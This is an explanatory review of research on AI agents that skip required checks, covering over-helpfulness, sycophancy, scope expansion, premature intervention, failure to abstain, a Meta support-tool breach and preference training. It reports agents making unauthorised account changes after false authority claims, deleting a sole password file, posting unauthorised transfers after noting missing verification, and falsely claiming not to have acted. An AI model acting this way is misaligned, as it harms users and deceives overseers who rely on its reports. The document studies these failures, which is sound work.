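Five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and the two that did were small. For the main analysis, Basta and colleagues dropped the scenarios that a model had already handled wrongly without pressure. That left Ministral 3B with 58 unauthorised changes in 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority, such as being a "board-certified specialist", which doesn't show who owns an email account. The model made unauthorised changes in 36% of the conversations that contained such claims, and in at most 5% for each other kind of pressure.

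Ministral 8B had the opposite problem. It refused half of the properly verified customers and falsely told another fifth that it had changed their address. If the study had counted only unauthorised changes, Ministral 8B would have appeared almost as safe as the large models.

These results show that several current models can hold to a prerequisite under pressure, but the test made this easy. The rule was short and explicit, and the system note included the verification result and an instruction to trust it. The MRI assistant, by contrast, would have to notice that it needed a record and find it. The simulated customers were also fairly clumsy, and none falsely claimed to have already passed verification, as some do in the tests of a safeguard called PolicyGuard. Every scenario was a version of the same email change.

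In a separate experiment, the same seven models answered exam-style questions, and a user then disagreed with them. Llama abandoned a correct answer in 96% to 100% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure, yet it never broke the email rule. So *sycophancy* in the form of giving in to a user who disagrees doesn't reliably predict that a model will skip a required check. A likely reason is that the model had something authoritative to rely on in the email task, but only its own answer in the exam questions.

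The exam questions also show what happens when developers tell a model to be more suspicious. Basta and colleagues borrowed two measures from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. H is the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve:

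- d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher when the model is better at telling right users from wrong ones
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is higher when the model is more reluctant to give way to anyone

With no special instruction, GPT-6 Luna gave way to claims of authority 6.7% of the time when the user was wrong and 60.8% of the time when the user was right. The instruction to be wary cut these figures to 0.7% and 31.9%. The model became more reluctant to give way (c rose from 0.60 to 1.40) but barely better at judging who was right (d′ rose from 1.75 to 1.86). Of the three models tested with the instruction, only Llama got better at telling users who were right from those who were wrong, and without the instruction it had given way to nearly everyone. An MRI assistant with a similar instruction might resist more patients who are wrong about the screening but also argue with more who are right.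 Access to the screening record would deal with both problems.

### When the state is harder to see

Agents do worse when they have to find out the state for themselves. Xie and colleagues used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the personality of a simulated customer, keeping versions that made an agent fail more often. Automatic checks removed customers who made the task impossible, for instance by inventing facts. On telecom support tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 81.5% with the benchmark's usual customer and 56.2% with the rewritten one. Two people reviewed 150 failures from several domains, and a third settled disagreements. They found that the customer had behaved fairly in 148 and that the agent had made a specific, identifiable mistake in 143.

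Xie and colleagues compared 139 pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4 succeeded with the usual customer and failed with the evolved one on the same task. One of the six recurring failures was "trusting unverified user reports", in which the agent accepts a customer's loose description of the state of a device or system although it has a diagnostic tool that could check it. For example, a customer might say that her phone's roaming is on when it is off. The agent then works on the wrong problem or closes the case.

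This failure often appeared with customers who gave little information and with customers who didn't correct the agent's wrong assumptions. In the second case, it is the customer who accommodates the agent. She doesn't object to something the agent has assumed, and the agent carries on as if she had confirmed it. If the MRI assistant wrote, "Since your screening is complete, I'll look at Thursday," many patients would say nothing because they would assume the clinic knows.

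The 139 pairs are all failures from a search designed to find them, so they can't show how often agents trust customers too much in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues also describe the links between behaviour and failure as associations, without claiming that one caused the other. The size of the effect depended heavily on which model played the customer. When other models played the same telecom personality, GPT-5.4's score fell by less than five points instead of 25.

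A log of events can settle many of these questions without relying on what anyone says. *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for online shops. All four authors work for Rezolve AI, which sells this kind of software. Their program replays the log one event at a time and updates the shopper's state after each one, tracking what is in the cart, whether checkout has started and whether the order is complete. It then compares the assistant's statements about the shopper with this state and flags any that don't match. The program doesn't check what shoppers say about themselves, but the same comparison would work for a shopper who writes, "Now that my order has gone through."

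The researchers tested four models on 90 real shopping sessions. When the models had only a summary of the session, between 2.4% and 8.5% of their answers wrongly reported that something had happened. When allowed to answer "unknown", they did so most of the time. When the prompt included the state computed from the log, at least 99.5% of the answers they gave were correct, but the researchers scored the answers against that same state, so the models only had to repeat what the prompt told them. The results still suggest that a developer who has a reliable log shouldn't ask a model to guess.

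Carvalho and colleagues also showed replies to 42 people, recruited from the company and the researchers' own contacts. On average, people rated their trust in the checked replies at 4.34 out of 7, against 3.53 for the unchecked ones. But in one scenario, the unchecked reply was an accurate summary except that it wrongly said checkout had started. Of the 21 people who saw that reply, 71% judged it factually correct, while only 29% of the 21 who saw the checked reply judged theirs correct.

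## Over-helpfulness and the failures that resemble it

When an assistant books an MRI scan for a patient who has not done the safety screening, the clinic can see which step is missing but not why. The model may have put her request ahead of the screening. It may also have misread her record, or passed the request to booking software that failed to reject it. The clinic needs to know the cause because making the model more cautious won't fix faulty booking software.

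*Over-helpfulness* is a disposition to satisfy the immediate request at the expense of what the task, its rules or the user's wider interest require. A disposition shows up across many cases, so a single premature booking isn't enough to show one. The name is a little misleading, because a patient who arrives on Thursday and has to go home unscanned has received less help than one who spent five minutes on the screening questions.

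Over-helpfulness explains a bad booking only if the assistant had evidence that the screening was incomplete, could have acted on that evidence, and set it aside because of the request. The clinic could test the last condition by running the same assistant overnight to tidy up patient records, with the same rules and booking function but nobody asking for an appointment. If the assistant books unscreened patients just as often, the request can't be the reason. If it does so only when a patient asks, and more often when she pushes, over-helpfulness becomes a plausible explanation. The test still wouldn't show where the tendency came from, and training is only one possible source.

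Several other failures can look much the same from outside:

| Failure | At the clinic | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-helpfulness | The assistant finds the screening unfinished in her record and books Thursday anyway | With the same record and no request for a slot, it leaves the booking alone |
| Sycophancy | It says she needs a screening, she disagrees, and it tells her she is right | Its account of the rule changes with her opinion, even when she isn't asking for a booking |
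| Scope expansion | She has done the screening and asks for Thursday; it books the slot and also cancels a physiotherapy session that clashes | The booking was allowed, and the cancellation stops if she says to change nothing else |
| Helping too soon | She is writing her own questions for the radiologist, and after the first one it writes the rest | It steps in before she shows any difficulty, and stops if it learns that she is managing |
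| Inability | It reads "screening started" as "screening finished" and books | If someone asks it only whether she has finished, it answers wrongly |
| Missing software check | It relies on the booking function to reject unscreened patients, and the function accepts her | A different model, or a plain web form, gets the same booking |

These can also occur together. An over-helpful model does much more damage, for instance, when the software behind it checks nothing.

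### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means compromising on what is true or good to please someone. It mostly affects what an assistant tells the user, while over-helpfulness affects what it does for them. An over-helpful assistant may describe a rule correctly and break it in the same message, for example by booking a patient for Thursday while reminding her that she still needs the screening required before booking.

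The opposite mismatch between the two can also occur, as it did for Llama 3.3 in the tests by Basta and colleagues. Developers can also work on the two separately. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, lists a 29 October change that made GPT-6's chat replies less flattering for free users. A change in tone like that does nothing to prompt an agent to open a screening record.

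### Doing more than the user asked

Scope expansion adds actions, whereas premature execution skips a required one. Both raise the question of what the assistant had permission to do, but scope expansion is easier to measure because the extra actions leave traces.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OverEager-Gen, a test that gives harmless requests to coding agents, which can run commands and edit files on a developer's computer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files, and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed it.

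In slightly simplified notation, the paper defines an overeager action *a* as one for which

a ∉ A and (W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅).

A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or by implication. W(a) is what action a changes, R(a) is what it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as password files. An agent that only considers deleting a file doesn't count as over-helpful. On the most natural reading, an assistant that books an unscreened patient doesn't either, because the patient asked for the booking and it was the clinic that had forbidden it.

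Qu and colleagues first ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with three different models. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had consented to. The figures are the share of runs with at least one overeager action:

| Model running in Claude Code | Permitted scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
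| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

So the models could usually stay within a boundary when someone had written it down. A general inability to hold back is therefore unlikely to explain the extra actions. But this doesn't show that the models were eager to please. Without a written boundary, they had to guess what the user would want, and some may have guessed badly.

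The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers picked these scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and kinds of trap at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. MiniMax's rate without the statement was 21.1% on one generated set of scenarios and 6.6% on another.

The main benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The researchers kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without setting off a trap and a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. The software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, a rival product that asks before it continues. Across the models tested in both, rates ranged from 11.8% to 27.7% in Claude Code and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands.

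OpenHands also completed more of the tasks (74.8%, against 69.9% for Claude Code), although its figures for overeager actions leave out runs that timed out. A clinic that measured its assistant's overeagerness would therefore be measuring the model and its surrounding software together, so it couldn't assume that the same model would behave the same way in another product.

Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determined which runs counted as overeager. A person rechecked 50 runs and found no missed cases, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most frequently flagged in the more permissive products, so the true rates there are probably somewhat lower.

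### Stepping in too soon

An assistant can also fail by taking over work that the user wanted to do herself, even if it does the work correctly. For example, a student who wants to solve an equation herself would not welcome a solution from the assistant after writing her first line.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon models step in. A small language model played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. A second model, the teacher, saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send one message, after which it took no further part. Waiting carried no penalty, because the teacher could always step in later.

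The four teacher models stepped in on 90% of attempts, after seeing an average of 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B typically stepped in before they had seen 100 characters, or about one sentence. On problems the student would have solved alone, these two models stepped in 98% and 100% of the time. Telling the models to intervene only if it was truly necessary made little difference.

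In another condition, the teachers saw the whole attempt and learned whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. They stepped in on 54% of attempts overall, but on fewer than 3% of those the student had got right. A simple urge to help doesn't easily explain this. The models almost always left the student alone when they had been told his answer was right, but they rarely waited to find out. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in service agents that act before completing their checks.

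Fifty people did the same job on 30 of the brain teasers, half of them under each condition. Those who saw the reasoning piece by piece stepped in on 74% of attempts, compared with 94% for the models, and did so much later, after 74% of the reasoning rather than 24%. The models gave away the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, compared with 5.4% for people. But when people knew that the student had got the answer right, they still commented 40% of the time, sometimes just to praise him, while the models stayed silent.

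The student solved only 14.4% of all the brain teasers alone, so some intervention was usually justified on those problems. The timing of the interventions is better evidence of over-assistance than their frequency. Across all the problems, help corrected a wrong answer in 25.5% of the attempts where a teacher stepped in, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. It did not reliably improve the student's work on a new problem of the same kind.

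However, Teo and colleagues used simulated students, who have no wish to do the work themselves. The study shows that models step in early, but not that they override what a real learner wants. The problems also had no required step that the teacher could skip, so the study doesn't show whether models that step in early also skip required steps. An MRI assistant, for example, might write a patient's questions for her and still insist on the screening.

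### Failing to hold back

A model may also book the scan because it can't tell that the booking is blocked. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues paired tasks that call for action with near-identical ones that don't. Their results give some idea of how often agents act when they shouldn't and how this failure relates to the agents' other abilities.

On average, the 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should have acted and 59.1% of those in which they should have held back. The gap suggests a lean towards action, but it wasn't universal. Claude Opus 4.7 handled both tasks correctly in 59.4% of pairs, almost the same as the 59.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but got there differently:

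| Model | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model that could do a task was more likely to hold back in the other half of the same pair, and found that restraint was largely independent of task skill. They measured this with the φ coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no results, which is 1 if a model always passes or fails both halves together and 0 if the results are unrelated. The average across the models was −0.10, and no model scored above 0.02. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

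People choosing an agent can learn little from a high task-completion score about whether the agent will stop when it should. The result is also evidence against the idea that agents fail to stop only because they are generally weak.

A negative φ doesn't show that the models are disposed to please. An agent that misses the one detail separating the two tasks will treat them alike, and whether it acts in both or refuses both, it will pass one and fail the other. This pushes φ below zero without any eagerness to please. The coefficient would also fall if a model's readiness to act varied from one request to the next, so it can't distinguish a model that overlooks the obstacle from one that disregards it.

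Some of the other results suggest that agents overlook problems. The models did best when the tools for the job were inadequate (67% of pairs) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). Conflicting evidence is easier to miss than an inadequate tool, although an agent without a suitable tool also has fewer chances to do the wrong thing.

Other results point towards over-helpfulness. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and posted unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway. An agent that has described the obstacle can't have overlooked it, so these cases are the study's best evidence of a disposition to over-help. But they are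 individual examples, and in other cases an agent may have received a warning in a long tool result without using it. Telling whether an agent lost the information or disregarded it requires a different kind of experiment.

The potential for damage made little difference to how often agents declined. They declined in 63.0% of the tasks that called for a change, such as sending an email, and in 62.0% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled the traveller's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Three tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

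In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. A clinic that read only the agent's messages in such a run would believe that no booking existed.

### Meta's account-recovery tool

On 31 May 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, discovered that outsiders had been using one of its AI-assisted support tools to reset other people's passwords. They could then log in to any account without two-factor authentication, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The breach began on 17 April, and the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that it affected 20,225 people.

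That number may be too high. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that Meta notified "at least" that many people. But in its letter, Meta describes its count for Nebraska, 37 users, as an upper bound, because some of the log-ins may have been legitimate. The same doubt presumably applies to the total.

Before a password is reset, the system should confirm that the person asking owns the account. That check failed, and the sources disagree about what to blame. According to the letter, the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and the fault was a bug in "a separate code path". Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to affected users a week later, attributes the breach to a bug in the account-recovery system and does not mention AI. Whittaker, who writes a newsletter on computer security, puts more of the blame on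 the chatbot, which he says hackers repeatedly tricked.

Both accounts could be accurate. Whether the model skipped a required step depends on which part of the system was supposed to check identity. If Meta had assigned that check to the recovery software, the model could reasonably pass a request along and rely on the software to reject it, as another model probably would have. But if Meta had told the model to confirm ownership itself and had given it the information to do so, the model skipped a required step. Neither the letter nor the notice specifies the model's instructions or the records it could see.

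Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary code, since a bug is easier to fix than a chatbot that strangers can manipulate. But its planned repair is consistent with its explanation. Meta said that before bringing the tool back, it would fix the identity check at the start of account recovery, and it announced no change to the model. A working check would have stopped the resets however compliant the chatbot was. The available evidence therefore points to a missing software check, and the incident should not be counted as a demonstrated case of over-helpfulness. The model may still have been too compliant. Logs of the chatbot's inputs and the recovery software's responses could show whether it was.

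Users deal with the model and its software as one assistant. That assistant gave strangers access to users' accounts, so "functioned as intended" is a weak defence of the product as a whole.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Whether an assistant has put a user's request ahead of her wider interest depends partly on how far it should look beyond her words. OpenAI sets out its position in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave. A model can fall short of these aims.

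OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, reproduced by Releasebot, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the announcement, the new version clarifies how a model should interpret people's intentions and use its judgement in unfamiliar situations, while remaining faithful to human direction and oversight. The revision also changes the guidance on controlling side effects and telling people about them.

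Following a user's intent can mean not doing exactly what she typed. The MRI patient wants a scan, and a slot that the clinic will have to cancel doesn't get her one. The same standard applies to the other failures. An assistant that cancels her physiotherapy without asking goes beyond her intent, and one that takes over her list of questions gives little weight to her agency.

In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an explanation from March 2026, OpenAI put more weight on acting, and expected a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects.

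An agent can do both if it fills in only details that depend on the user's preferences, such as which Thursday she means. The explanation also describes a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The clinic's rule and the patient's request conflict in this way.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also records that on 18 August the company clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance would apply to a request that begins "Now that the screening is out of the way".

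## Whether helpfulness training makes models skip steps

OpenAI wants its models to serve what a user intends, but a model's behaviour also depends on what its training rewarded. The usual explanation of skipped steps blames *helpfulness training*, meaning training on preferences between answers, whether people or other models supply them. The explanation has four premises:

1. People and reward models that judge one reply at a time prefer a reply that delivers something to one that asks a question or puts the task off. (A *reward model* is the second model in preference training, which learns to predict what people will like.)
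2. Training on these judgements makes a model presume what it doesn't know and answer too early.
3. The habit carries over from answers to tool calls.
4. When a user's request conflicts with the procedure, the request wins.

The explanation depends on all four. For instance, if the habit didn't carry over to tool calls, a model might routinely guess what ambiguous questions mean and still open the screening record before every booking.

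### One reply or the whole conversation

Suppose raters score each reply out of 10 without seeing what happens next, and they give "You're booked for Thursday" an 8 and a safety question a 5. A model trained to raise this score will learn to book without asking the safety question first.

Now suppose the score covers the whole conversation and its result. A completed scan earns 10 points. A scan that the clinic has to cancel on the day loses 20, for the empty slot and the patient's wasted journey. Answering the safety questions loses 1, for the patient's effort. One in four unscreened patients can't have the scan. If the assistant finds this out by asking, it makes no booking, and the result scores 0.

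| | Score for the reply alone | Average score for the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 8 | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 |
| Ask the safety questions first | 5 | 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 |

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. Asking first scores higher only if more than 5% of unscreened patients can't have the scan (20p > 1, where p is that share). If only 2% couldn't, booking at once would score higher even when the whole conversation is judged. So judging whole conversations wouldn't guarantee that a model learns the clinic's rule. The developer would also have to deduct points for breaking it.

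Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a paper from Microsoft and the University of Maryland, express the same difference in two formulas. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the model that maximises one of these averages:

- one reply: E[U(θ, q, a)]
- whole conversation: E[U(θ, q, [a, o]*, a)]

θ is the user's goal, q is her first message, a is a reply from the assistant, o is what she writes back, and U is how useful the result is to her. The term [a, o]* stands for any number of exchanges before the final reply. A safety question earns little under the first formula unless the rater imagines the exchange that would follow. The first average also runs over what raters in a lab suppose that users want, which may differ from what real users want.

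Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that preference training explains why chatbots rarely ask questions, but they didn't train any models to test this. They found that more than 23% of 600 real queries left out something important, and that GPT-4 usually answered such queries directly. This fits the conjecture, but they had no version of GPT-4 without preference training for comparison.

### What the judges prefer

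There is some direct evidence that the preferences used in training disfavor answers that contain questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched UltraFeedback, a training dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and found questions in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones.

The gap is small, and the count was crude because it treated "Would you like more detail?" the same as a question that the answer depended on. Some answers with questions may also have lost because they were worse in other ways. UltraFeedback is synthetic, so the pattern is evidence about automated judges more than about people.

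*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) compared two ways of ranking the same clarifying questions for training. A model wrote several clarifying questions for each of a set of factual questions that different people might mean differently, such as one about "football". In one version of the training, an off-the-shelf reward model, built from 3.8 million judgements of single replies, ranked the clarifying questions. In the other, simulated users with different answers in mind replied to each clarifying question, the system answered them, and the rank depended on how many of them got the answer they expected.

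The scores below measure how well the final answers matched what the users wanted, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Base model | Before preference training | Judged on the question alone | Judged on the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead clearly helped. But because every candidate in this comparison was a clarifying question, the result shows only that a judge of single replies is bad at picking out useful questions, not that it prefers answers over questions.

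In another of their experiments, the models could either answer or ask. Before preference training, Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time. After training on the simulated outcomes, it asked about 56% of the time, even though the researchers had settled every tie in favour of answering directly. Llama 3 went from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%. So preference training can make a model more likely to ask. The researchers didn't run the same experiment with judgements of single replies, which might have made the models ask less often.

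These models are old, but later work has taken up the idea. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Developers also still train models by judging finished replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes a stage that aims to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless by having a reward model score the model's responses to 75,815 prompts.

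### What the training changes

Shaikh and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether preference training makes models presume. They counted three *grounding acts*, moves that check or show understanding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took real conversations in which one person supported, taught or persuaded another, and had GPT-3.5 write the first person's next message at each point. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

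To find out why, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions during each of two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate sample conversations, which made no measurable difference to how well its grounding acts matched those of human supporters. The second stage used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The longer DPO continued, the less closely the model matched people in when it used grounding acts. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and agreement with people was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

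Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback showed a similar decline. DPO lowered agreement by 42.5% on average, and an older method that uses a reward model lowered it by 39.0%.

Agreement can fall without the model asking any less, though. These are the shares of messages in the emotional-support conversations that contained each act:

| Grounding act | Human supporters | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
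|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

After preference training, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions and acknowledged more. It almost never asked for clarification before or after, so the training can't have removed a habit of clarifying. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the training made the model worse at judging when to check. A supporter asking a sad person about her friends is also doing something very different from an assistant looking up a safety screening.

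Larger models do answer too early, at least when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete task instructions into pieces. In one task, the model has to work out a man's profit from buying, repairing and selling a house. In the split version, the user first says only that a friend sold his home and asks what his profit was. The purchase price, the cost of the repairs and the rise in value come in later messages, so a model that gives a figure straight away has to make them up.

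Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop.

The models could often still do the tasks, but their performance became erratic. The researchers ran each task ten times under each condition. They measured a model's best performance by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best performance fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled.

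They attribute part of this to premature answers. The models proposed complete solutions before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier mistakes. The scoring makes this explanation more convincing. Each conversation was scored on its best answer, so an early wrong answer did not lower the score by itself, and the harm must have come from what the model did afterwards. Performance improved by only about 1% when the system prompt warned the models that the user's instructions would probably be incomplete and spread over several messages.

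But all 15 models were finished products, so the study can't show which part of their training caused the problem. Models also don't always answer too early. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations, with a penalty for every extra exchange. GPT-4.1, which did badly with split instructions, came close to the best possible score in this test. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user meant, but it took so many turns that its score was strongly negative.

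### From answers to tool calls

The claim that a habit formed in answering questions carries over to tool calls has the least evidence. A user can ignore a wrong answer, but a tool call can book the last slot on Thursday.

One of Laban and colleagues' six tasks gives this idea some support, because it required models to write tool calls. In one example, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist and only later says which artists to include and how long each should play. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8% on the tool calls when it got the full instruction at once and 36.3% when the instruction was split across messages. On the mathematics problems, it fell from 90.2% to 64.3%. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9% on the tool calls and from 91.7% to 70.7% on the mathematics. The weakness therefore appears in both kinds of output. But the models lacked information from the user, and none of these tasks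 had a required check that they could skip.

Llama 3.3 is a counterexample. In tests by Basta and colleagues, its tendency to please users in conversation didn't extend to actions that required verification.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to model training, developers often skip preference training for agent work. They start from a model that already follows instructions and go straight to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. The agent could still inherit habits from its starting model, which may have had preference training from someone else. But reinforcement learning can also replace those habits, or lead the agent to skip steps for a different reason.

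### When a request meets a rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether models would follow a rule in the system prompt when breaking it allowed a cheaper purchase. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant, which had to choose among five suppliers after an employee asked for printer toner. A regulation called for purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two.

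The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine, and the pressure from managers and employees. These are the results for five of the models, as the percentage of runs in which the assistant chose a certified supplier:

| Model | Rule as a command | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine, urgent deadline | The same, with an order to obey the law whatever the user asks |
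|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 9 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 0 | 8 |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of 10 or 20 points mean little, but some differences were much larger. When the rule was stated as a command and no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time, even though complying nearly doubled the price. Models therefore don't always put the request ahead of the rule. When the wording was neutral and there was a small fine and a deadline, no model complied in more than 9% of runs.

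The assistants mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified, but recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. Some of the agents in AgentAbstain similarly described an obstacle and carried on. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that urgency sways the models because they were trained to be helpful.

Their own results allow other explanations. The company told the assistant to care about cost and delivery times, so an assistant that chose the cheap supplier was following one of its operator's instructions over another. The neutral wording stated that a regulation existed but included no command to follow it. The effect of fines is also hard to explain as eagerness to please. Adding a small fine to the command lowered Gemini's compliance from 100% to 34%, although the employee's request stayed the same. Gemini seems to have treated the small fine as a cost worth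 paying. With a large fine, it complied every time.

None of the conditions varied the training, but the researchers compared the models by how developers described their training and found no pattern. Both the most and the least compliant models included some whose developers stressed agent tasks and some whose developers described them as safety-aligned assistants. This is only weak evidence against a link, because a sentence in a developer's documentation is a poor measure of training. The rule also restricted which supplier to choose, not the order of steps, and the assistant only recommended a purchase.

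Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, reports a larger effect in stronger models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received six sets of business data that showed a correlation but not its cause. In one, staff at a firm wrote reports 40% faster after the firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its working methods at the same time. Each model pointed out specific problems of this kind in 91.7% to 100% of its responses when prompted for an academic analysis, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when prompted for advice that a manager could use.

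The models clearly had the knowledge to identify the problems. After a single follow-up message asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they included the problems in between 71.4% and 100% of the cases where they had first left them out. Caution also depended on the question. Five of the six practical prompts took some action for granted, for instance by asking how to present it to management, and only one of the 200 responses to these prompts was properly cautious. The sixth asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. Three of the models responded cautiously to it every time, and Gemini did so four times out of ten.

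This resembles the case of the patient who writes "Now that the screening is out of the way". The user treats a question as settled, and the model helps with whatever comes next. But Okumura noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and only one prompt was the open kind.

The main comparison is also uneven, because the academic prompt explicitly asked the models to consider causal relationships, which is the caution the study measured. It would have been fairer to ask for practical advice in both conditions and, in one of them, tell the models that the company's procedure required a check for other causes. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored the responses, although its scores agreed with Okumura's own blind scores on 90% of the 50 practical responses Okumura checked. The study varied only the prompts, and the models only gave written advice.

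### Whether any of the studies varied training

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they vary training? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | amount and type of training | yes | agreement with people about when to check understanding |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | how the judge ranked clarifying questions | yes | answers to ambiguous questions |
| Herlihy and colleagues | missing details, prompts | no | type of reply, usefulness of recommendations |
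| Laban and colleagues | whether instructions arrived whole or in pieces | no | task scores |
| Okamoto and colleagues | wording, fines, social pressure | no | choice of supplier |
| Okumura | academic or practical prompt | no | warnings about weak evidence |

The two studies that changed the training used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and gave them conversations or trivia. The two that tested requests that conflicted with a rule or with caution used newer models but did not change their training. None of these studies compared a model before and after helpfulness training on a task with required steps. The argument therefore combines findings about different models doing different tasks, so its conclusion is less certain than any single finding.

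### Rewards for finishing the task

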